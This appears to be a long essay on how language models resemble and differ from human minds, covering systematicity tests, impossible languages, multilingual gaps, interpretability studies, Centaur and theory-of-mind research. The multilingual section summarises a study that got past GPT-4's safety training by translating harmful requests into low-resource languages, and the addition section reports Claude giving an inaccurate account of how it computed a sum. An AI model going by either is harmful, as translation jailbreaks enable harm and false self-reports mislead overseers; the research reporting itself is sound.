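Later work found that the network's flexibility was quite limited. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained on correct answers only. They kept the original examples but gave it 100 new instructions, with every assignment of words to colours. It was perfect on 51 instructions, partly right on 24 and always wrong on 25. Its training had included only rules that produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word meaning "repeat five times", but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". On one instruction, its accuracy was 62 per cent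 when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 puzzles that Lake and Baroni had held back to test the network. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of them used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training. The network's lowest success rate on any puzzle was 41 per cent.

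Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions, but they strongly suspect that people would do better than the network. They also argue, reasonably, that matching human scores would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who in 1988 wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. For predicting behaviour, the more useful finding is that the network could succeed on one instruction and fail on a very similar one, which a test of only ten instructions could easily miss.

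General-purpose models had similar trouble for a while. GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task. *DecompSR* (2025) tested models on short stories about where things were relative to one another. On the easiest questions, GPT-4o answered 99 per cent correctly in English but 37 per cent when nonsense words replaced the vocabulary, and o4-mini fell from 99 to 51 per cent. The prompt included examples in both vocabularies, but people might also find it difficult to work out the nonsense words from them.

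These scores are probably a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can work out unfamiliar rules and use them together, at least in small games. It is uncertain how often leading models still solve one problem but fail similar ones.

### Languages that nobody speaks

A learner can also be more flexible than people, by learning languages that they can't. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children learn to talk quickly because they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", and learn languages that people can't learn as well as those they can. If so, studying these programs would reveal little about how people learn.

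In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering English in ways that no known language resembles. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version of the BabyLM collection. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others moved a grammatical marker. In the version closest to English, the marker P, for a plural verb, came straight after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". In the altered version it came four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P". Linguists generally hold that no human language has a rule that depends on counting words like this.

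The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 reached lower perplexities in fewer training steps on ordinary English than on the altered versions. Kallini and colleagues took this as strong evidence against Chomsky's claim.

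In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. They pointed out that the hardest version put the words of every sentence in a new random order, so there was no word order to learn. The next hardest used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so learning it amounted to learning many languages at once. Any learner would find these two versions difficult. But GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English, and Bowers and Mitchell think a learner with human expectations about grammar should not have done so.

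Experiments in more languages have weakened the case that GPT-2 learns human grammar more easily than unnatural grammar. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine real languages with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. In seven of the nine languages, it learned a fully reversed version at least as easily as the original. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used other training settings, which might explain some of the disagreement. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large gap in favour of natural text, with an average penalty of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text, but this came from a single training run for each version.

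Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on the matching ordinary English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | 84% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 22% | 17% |
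| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The Qwen models' smaller gaps seem to come mostly from earlier training, or from other differences between the Qwen and GPT-2 families, although Jia and colleagues attribute them to size. These models had trained on 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they were trained on the altered English, so they only had to adapt what they had learned. The smallest Qwen model is about four times the size of GPT-2, and its gap on the late verb marker is already down to 2.2 per cent. Making the model 28 times larger only reduces the gap to 1.2 per cent.

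Models find some unnatural languages much harder than English, so the evidence doesn't support the strongest form of Chomsky's claim. It does support a weaker version, that models easily learn some patterns that no human community uses. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose redesigning models so that their preferences match human ones more closely. For example, they suggest limiting a model's almost perfect memory for recent words, which may be one reason it can handle rules that people would not.

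We know less about the human side, since raising a child on reversed English would be unethical. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults a few real and invented grammatical rules. The adults could learn both, but activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain closely involved in language, increased only as they learned the real ones. People can evidently treat an unnatural rule as a puzzle, but holding a fluent conversation that way would be much harder.

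### Kalamang from a book

Kalamang, the New Guinea language that Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from a grammar book, is a more practical test. Its grammar differs a lot from English grammar. According to a sketch in *An Incomplete Loop* (2024), the verb comes after its object, nouns have no plural form, and there are no words for "a" or "the".

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues ran the test on several earlier models and one person. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct translation. The person scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang and 51.6 when translating into English, while the best model scores were 45.8 and 44.7.

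A year later, Gemini 1.5 roughly equalled the person at translating into Kalamang but was still worse at translating into English. In 2025 Meta reported that its model Llama 4 Maverick, given the whole book, scored 50.8 into Kalamang and 46.7 into English. With only half the book, its score into Kalamang was slightly higher, at 54.0. The best models now may well do better, but the results up to 2025 put models close to one diligent beginner and a long way from speaking the language.

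Models and people probably reach these scores in different ways. The book explains that *leng* means "village" and that an ending turns it into *lenget*, "villager". Seth Aycock and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that such explanations do little to improve a model's translations. They also got similar scores by training a small conventional translation model on the example sentences alone. Information about grammar did help models with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. A model that translates well may therefore be unable to apply a rule that the book states plainly.

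### More languages, unevenly

In most other respects, models have a far greater range than people. Few people speak more than a handful of languages well, while Qwen3's training text covered more than a hundred. But the world has about 7,000 languages, and most have very little written text.

How well a model works in a language depends on the amount of text available, which can be small even when the language has many speakers. More than 40 million people speak Yoruba, but it is rare online. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025 on professionally translated exam questions, the model scored about 91 per cent in Spanish and about 81 in Yoruba. The Yoruba score is good, but the model made about twice as many mistakes on the same questions. We wouldn't expect a doctor who speaks both languages fluently to know less medicine in one of them.

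Safety training can also fail to carry over from one language to another. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. People's moral judgements can change with language too. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But we wouldn't expect someone who speaks both English and Zulu to refuse to help with a burglary when asked in English and then agree when asked in Zulu.

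### One idea, several languages

Despite these gaps, researchers who look inside models find that a good deal of knowledge is shared across languages rather than stored separately for each. In 2025 a team at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same internal features (patterns of activity that stand for particular ideas) represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages. Other features then determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language.

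Bilingual people show something similar. In 2014 João Correia and colleagues scanned the brains of Dutch-English bilinguals as they listened to the names of animals. A program trained to recognise the brain activity for words in one language identified their translations in the other with better than chance accuracy. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which English, Chinese and French speakers who heard the same story showed activity in a common conceptual space. Models trained on the three languages developed the same space.

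Neither people nor models keep their languages completely separate. Viorica Marian and Michael Spivey found in 1999 that when Russian-English bilinguals heard *marka*, the Russian word for a stamp, they often glanced at a marker pen, so their English was active even when they didn't need it. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues found that when Llama 2 translated from French into Chinese, it often gave the highest probability to the English word partway through its layers.

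Models resemble people less in how they use what they have learned. A bilingual person who reads in a French newspaper that a bridge has closed can tell a friend about it in English. Lynn Chua and colleagues found in 2024 that models that could translate well still often failed to answer questions in one language about facts they had learned in another. So a model's correct answer in English makes a correct answer in Yoruba more likely, but much less certain than it would be for a person who speaks both.

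### Fluency as evidence of competence

People routinely judge one another's competence by how they speak. This is usually sensible, because most people who can talk fluently and precisely about pensions had to learn about pensions first. Difficulty with speech is a less reliable sign of incompetence. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Language and much of thought are separable in the human brain, even though they normally develop together.

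A language model can become fluent long before it becomes competent. GPT-BERT, the BabyLM winner, came close to human judgements of grammar but barely beat chance on basic facts. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting plausible text on every subject, whether or not it has learned enough to be right.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before hearing an answer, we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the speaker understands the subject. Among people, 90 per cent of those who understand it can give a fluent, technical answer, but only 10 per cent of those who don't. A fluent answer then raises the chance that a person understands to:

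0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent

A model might be fluent 99 per cent of the time when it is competent and 95 per cent of the time when it isn't. The same answer then raises the chance only to:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51 per cent

Today's leading models have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, but the evidence of their ability is the proofs, not how well they write. Clumsy language can still be a useful warning, since it often means the model had little text to learn from.

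A better check is to vary the task. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) notes that small changes in formatting can drastically change a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with insurance claims could change the names, reverse who owes money to whom, and ask again in the customer's language. A human clerk who explained one answer well would not need most of these checks.

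## Does behaving like a person mean thinking like one?

When a person and a machine explain a decision in the same words, it is riskier to assume that they reached it in much the same way than it would be with two people. Deep Blue played chess at the world champion's level by searching through far more positions than any person could consider. Language models are harder to judge, because they learned from human writing and may have acquired some human methods along with the words. Researchers have looked for these methods inside the models, and have also tested whether answers that match people's still do so when the question is changed.

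### Predicting in both directions

Researchers often compare a model with a brain by showing both the same pictures. They record how strongly each neuron responds, look for a weighted sum of the model's internal values that predicts those responses, and test that sum on pictures they held back. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) applied this method to the inferior temporal cortex, a part of a monkey's brain that helps it recognise objects. The networks' internal values predicted the neurons' responses well.

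In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Toronto tried the reverse, using monkeys' neurons to predict the values inside vision models. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) says they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Reverse Predictivity*, models that could explain about half of the variation in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. But predictions between two monkeys' neurons worked about equally well in both directions.

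A vision model may predict the neurons' activity better than the neurons predict the model's because it contains much of their information and a great deal that they lack. Similarly, a patient's full medical record predicts their shoe size much better than their shoe size predicts the record. The result also depends on how many independent ways the model's units vary, so part of the gap may arise because there is more to predict in the model than in the neurons.

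The features that vision models share with brains seem to matter for behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that the model units that best matched neurons were better than the worst-matched units at predicting which objects people and monkeys would find hard to tell apart. Someone using a vision model to predict human mistakes might therefore do better with some of its units than with others.

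The gap between the two directions depends partly on how the model was trained. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a training penalty that made a vision model concentrate its variation in fewer dimensions. The share of variation in the model's units that monkey neurons could explain rose from 12 to 29 per cent, although the training used no brain data, while the model became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. A model that varies in fewer ways is easier to predict, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that it recognises objects more like a monkey does.

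### How much does a match with the brain prove?

Predicting brain activity is a fairly weak test of whether a model works as the brain does. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with markedly different designs, which can't all work as the brain does, and found that they predicted the activity of monkey neurons almost equally well.

*Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) used models that had learned only from text to predict how brains responded to 1,000 captioned photographs. The predictions followed much the same pattern in humans and in macaques, which have no language. The human results alone could therefore have been mistaken for evidence that human vision is organised around language. Commenting on language models and the brain in *Language Models*, Antonello (2026) points out that such methods are correlational and can't establish causes without other experiments.

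One possible explanation for these matches is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. For example, a vision model and a language model may both represent a dog as more like a wolf than a teapot. If the hypothesis also holds for brains, as some researchers propose, it would explain why Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues could match layers of language models to brain recordings of people listening to an audiobook.

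*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on three benchmarks, vision models stopped becoming more similar to primates, and sometimes became less similar, as they approached or passed human accuracy. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues at Meta concluded that networks and brains probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, even where they represent similar things. They compared the brain with the signals that adjust a network during training, and found that the order and location of these signals did not fit the brain's organisation.

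### Switching off the brain-like parts

Another approach is to remove the brain-like parts of a model and see whether it can still do the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* with 17 language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAAB, in which "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should be followed by "risk".

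People had already solved the same kind of puzzle with pictures while electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers took the signal from the front of the head just after the eyes landed on each picture, and calculated how similar the signals were for each pair of patterns. They then examined the models' attention heads, the components that draw in information from other tokens. A head counted as brain-like if pairs of patterns that produced similar signals in people also tended to produce similar outputs from the head.

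They also ranked the heads by their effect on the answer. To do this, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from an intact prompt, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

Removing the heads with the largest effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing only 125 of these from its 5,120 heads brought accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On average, removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than random removal, and only once almost a quarter of the heads were gone.

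The researchers selected the first group of heads for their effect on the answer, so those heads were bound to matter. The comparison between brain-like and random heads is more informative. Removing brain-like heads was worse than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain-like heads did contribute something.

On average, nearly half of the most brain-like heads attended especially to the symbol that appeared only once, such as "risk" in the example, as did a similar share of all heads. People also tended to look at that symbol, and in all 17 models, the heads that focused on it most had attention patterns that partly matched human gaze. Yet removing heads of this kind usually did less damage than removing random heads, so a model can attend to what a person would look at and make little use of it.

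The experiment used only eight patterns and one kind of brain signal, and other heads may have made up for some of those removed. Other studies have found a closer connection between resemblance and function. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues located the language units in 18 models by comparing responses to sentences and to strings of non-words, a method neuroscientists use on people. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' language, whereas disabling random units didn't. The language units also matched human brain activity better than random units did. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva reported in 2026 that training a model to be worse at predicting brain activity made it worse at language tasks.

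Pinier and colleagues say the results don't necessarily conflict, because those studies selected different components and tested different abilities. Resemblance to the brain may be a reasonable way to find the parts of a model that handle language in general, but a poor way to work out how the model solves a particular puzzle.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues, by contrast, that people and models share mechanisms for everyday reasoning. It reports an experiment that disabled attention heads and measured the effect on both accuracy and agreement with people. Both measures are needed because a model that loses accuracy can become either more or less like a person.

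### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes follow a single calculation through a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. Most people learn at school to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model took two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the rough size of the answer, somewhere around 92.
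2. The other worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had developed its own way of adding during training.

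People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them. The model's account is unusual because it clearly described a standard procedure when the model had used a different one. A person who described carrying the 1 in such a simple sum would probably have done it.

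This matters for predicting errors. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85. A model that overestimates the size of the sum might get the last digit right but answer 105, a mistake we would not expect from someone using the school method.

Other traces look more like human thought. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes Claude choosing a rhyming word first and then writing a line that leads to it, as a human poet might. In another case, Claude started from the expected answer to a calculation and worked out steps that would lead to it, as many students have done with the answers at the back of a textbook. These examples may not be typical, since Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

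### Centaur

A model that doesn't work as a person does may still be able to predict what a person will do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, introduced Centaur, the most ambitious attempt so far to make such predictions. Binz and colleagues collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each record as text. A typical record gives the instructions and then lists what the participant saw, chose and won in each round.

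The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B and added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training adjusted only the new parameters, and only to improve predictions of the participants' choices. It took about five days on a single GPU.

For the main test, the researchers held back the records of a tenth of the participants. They scored each prediction with the same penalty as in pre-training, −log *p*, where *p* is now the predicted probability of the participant's actual choice.

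| Predictor | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models of the particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well on variations that were not in its training data. After training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it could predict people's choices in a version with magic carpets. It predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training included no studies of logical reasoning. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal values were better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people playing the carpet game, even though the extra training had used no brain data.

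### What was Centaur using?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in the choices and taking too little account of the tasks. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways. One version removed the instructions. Another also removed the descriptions of each round, leaving only a string of choices such as J, J, I. The third replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text said.

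Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced. It did so on two of the four even when it was given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to output J is the least convincing of the three tests. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the text showed the participant sometimes pressing I. Someone who understood the order could reasonably infer that the participant was ignoring it. But no such explanation works for the bare string of choices, which doesn't describe a task. Centaur must have been using regularities in the choices, such as how often people repeat themselves.

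Those regularities are real features of human behaviour, so a model should be able to use them, but it shouldn't rely on them alone. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur did worse than the psychologists' models on some tasks when they removed the history of earlier choices. That would be a serious limitation for anyone who wants to predict how people will react to something for the first time.

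Binz and colleagues did not reply to questions about the critique in time for Live Science's article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that the critique did not refute the wider research programme, because it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original text. But he thought it was enough to shift the burden of proof. Liu and Ding themselves say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

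Centaur can also differ from people by outperforming them. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found it could recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman reaction times. A psychologist would expect any theory of human memory to include the usual limit of about seven digits. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues call the collection of experiments a valuable resource but dispute that the model contributes to a theory of cognition.

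A related problem appears when Centaur has to generate a whole session itself. In the main test, it was given everything the participant had done so far, so an early error could not affect later predictions. When it generates the session, its later choices depend on its own earlier ones. Binz and colleagues ran three such simulations and found that the results resembled human ones. But Musslick and colleagues (2025), who evaluated Centaur as a stand-in for human participants, concluded that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's when it generated the choices itself.

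### Shaming an elder, or shaving him

A more direct test of whether a model responds to meaning is to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be perfect. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues rewrote 30 of those scenarios, sometimes by changing a single letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models, including Centaur, to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original scenarios or the rewritten ones.

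| Scenario, with the change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94, +0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in → an elderly mosquito | −2.36, +1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60, −1.35 | +3.86, +3.81 |
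| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner → for its key | +3.36, −0.47 | +3.64, +3.74 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the rewritten ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.64 for Llama. Centaur reached 0.61, so its training on ten million human choices hadn't helped here.

The model was often off by more than 3 points, and disagreement among the raters can't explain errors that large. People did disagree more about the rewritten scenarios, which are strange, but about 187 people rated each version, so the average for a scenario should be accurate to within a few tenths of a point.

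Schröder and colleagues think that models generalise to similar strings of tokens rather than similar meanings. Their results fit this explanation for the models they tested, but GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably handle many of these sentences correctly. The study still shows why unfamiliar scenarios are useful in tests. The correlation of 0.95 across 464 familiar scenarios could have come from a model that judged the actions or from one that reacted to the words' usual associations, and it took 30 unfamiliar scenarios to tell the two apart.

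### Reading other minds

Psychologists have a similar dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A typical test describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and a girl who has never seen inside it. To answer correctly that she expects chocolate, the reader has to keep her belief separate from the facts. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved many such tests, about as well as young children. But Schröder and colleagues cite later experiments in which models ignored small changes to the story. When the bag was transparent, for instance, the girl could see the popcorn, but some models still said she expected chocolate.

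Stories like these are common in textbooks, so a model might answer from memory. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used games in which a player has to anticipate an opponent who is also adapting. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of several language models.

In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. A simple player looks for patterns in the employer's choices. A more sophisticated player realises that the employer is also looking for patterns, and that shirking now will make an inspection more likely later. The human players' choices best fitted the more sophisticated strategy. People earned more than the AI players did in five of the seven combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1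 when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's choice before choosing.

That prompt raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. It also raised the payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though Gemini's predictions were less accurate than coin tosses. Gemini's improvement therefore can't have come from predicting its opponent's choices accurately. Players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

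The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors played against opponents with three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people.

Sohail and colleagues collected their model data between August and October 2025, and stronger models have come out since. We can no longer reasonably say that language models can pass these tests only by repeating familiar stories. But the researchers inferred each player's reasoning from its choices, and they acknowledge that different processes can produce the same choices.

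### Judging whom to trust

A model may also consider the same evidence as people but combine it differently. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem compared over 43,000 simulated decisions by AI models with the judgements of about 1,000 people. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter and how to rate a boss (TechRadar, *'They are not human'*). People and models both favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned.

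People tended to form an overall impression, while the models assessed each trait separately. For example, a parent who likes a very warm babysitter with little experience may think her more capable than her record suggests. If a model scores the traits separately, her warmth would be less likely to raise its estimate of her competence, so it might reject her where the parent would not.

Knowing what people value in a babysitter would therefore help predict which candidate a model prefers when one is better in every respect, but it would help less when each is better in some respects. The researchers also found that the models had "predictable and systematic" biases of their own. Someone who studied a particular model's decisions could presumably learn to anticipate its biases.

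### Is prediction enough?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that systems like these are neither minds nor theories of minds. In 2024 they published a mathematical argument that learning to behave like a person in all possible situations, from examples of human behaviour alone, would take an infeasible amount of computation. This is because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of details that can vary. Just 60 yes-or-no details give about 10¹⁸ situations, and no set of examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The researchers therefore regard present systems as at best decoys, which seem to capture human thought but distort our picture of it.

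The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Human behaviour is highly structured, and particular learning methods may suit that structure. Even if the proof is sound, it is about matching people across all possible inputs. Schröder and colleagues take it to mean that language models must fail to respond like people on some inputs. This much weaker conclusion leaves open whether such inputs are common in ordinary use.

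Another reply is that prediction can be useful without a shared mechanism. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. Binz and colleagues give an example of how Centaur could help psychologists find better theories. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model suggested that people counted the positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert only if there was a tie. This rule fit the choices better than earlier theories did, but not as well as Centaur.

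The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule, which averaged the two strategies, fitted the data as well as Centaur and was simple enough to understand. As a benchmark, Centaur showed that the choices the first rule missed were predictable, but the psychologists still had to work out why people made them.

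A predictor whose mechanism nobody understands is most useful when new cases resemble old ones. A tide table works until someone builds a barrage across the estuary, and then we need to know how tides work. Similarly, a model that has matched people on a thousand surveys may be a good guide to the next ordinary survey, but the match can disappear when the wording is unusual, as it did with the rewritten moral scenarios. Users can check the model's predictions against a few real people, although critics ask why researchers should then use the model at all. The best answer is probably that testing on a model costs less. A researcher could try 50 versions of a questionnaire on a model and test only the most promising three on people.

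### Who has more practice?

Language models may have an advantage in predicting people, because they learn from a vast record of people arguing, apologising, making plans and explaining their mistakes. People have no comparable record of how models behave, and few had talked to a capable language model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

One of Centaur's results shows that experience with people may be of little help in predicting machines. In an earlier study, people played four economic games in which they had to predict the choices of either other people or an artificial agent whose choices had similar overall statistics. When Binz and colleagues simulated the study, Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64 per cent of the time, but the agent's only 35 per cent. The human players had also predicted people better than the agent.

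But the agent in that study was not a language model. AI assistants learned from human text and, according to one account, they simulate human-like characters, so our experience of other people may be more useful with them. The models' advantage is also uneven, because much of human life never gets written down. Even Centaur's collection of experiments is heavily biased towards educated people in rich Western countries.

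Researchers can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, change one word, or disable a component and see what happens. But what they learn may not last, because a company may replace its model within months, whereas a person's habits usually change slowly. A user who knows the old model well will then have to find out which of its habits the new one shares.

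## Why might imagining oneself in the machine's place fail?

Few people who use an AI assistant have asked it the same question a thousand times, so they mostly predict what it will do the way they predict other people. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about how people predict one another, and the answer affects how well the same method should work on a machine.

### Two ways to predict a person

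Imagining oneself in the machine's place may fail because we use our own minds as a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, simulation theory holds that we represent other people's mental states by generating similar states in ourselves. To predict how a colleague will solve a problem, we solve it ourselves, then adjust if the colleague is much better or worse at it. To predict a choice, we imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, decide what we would do, and expect them to do the same.

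The rival answer, called theory-theory, is that people know general rules about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* compares these rules to the "naïve physics" that people use for objects. One such rule is that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. We can apply this rule to a stamp collector even if we can't imagine wanting the stamp.

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two men who reach an airport 30 minutes late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the people asked who would be more upset, 96 per cent said the second man. Supporters of simulation doubt that so many people had learned a rule about narrowly missed flights, and think they imagined being him. But a general rule that near misses are more upsetting would give the same answer, and many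 researchers now think people use both rules and imagination to predict how others will react.

Predicting a machine's behaviour from rules should fail differently from imagining oneself in its place. A rule learned from people may be wrong about an AI, but a user who notices can replace it, for example with the rule that an assistant without notes forgets each conversation. Someone who imagines being the AI has only a human mind to do it with. They can pretend to have different beliefs or desires, but it is much harder to pretend to have learned from trillions of words and to remember nothing of yesterday.

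### Treating things as people

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people reason about non-human things by starting from what they know best, themselves and other people. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of the research, notes that people can think about other minds by projecting their own or by applying more abstract knowledge. Epley and colleagues expected reliance on knowledge of humans to be stronger in people who want company and in people who badly want to make sense of something. In a 2010 study led by Waytz, people whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say that the computers seemed to have minds of their own. People may therefore be most tempted to reason about a machine as if it were human when its behaviour is hardest to predict.

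People also apply their manners to computers. In 2000, Nass and Moon reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned their favours. In the politeness experiment, from 1994, students took a lesson from a desktop computer that then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the lesson on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5.

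Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of 20 and did not find the same result. The average was 5.7 on both computers. Perhaps people are only polite to technology that is new to them. The participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared a network, and been polite to both. Nass and Moon themselves attributed their findings to social habits and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain them. A person can be polite to a machine out of habit without having any view about how it thinks.

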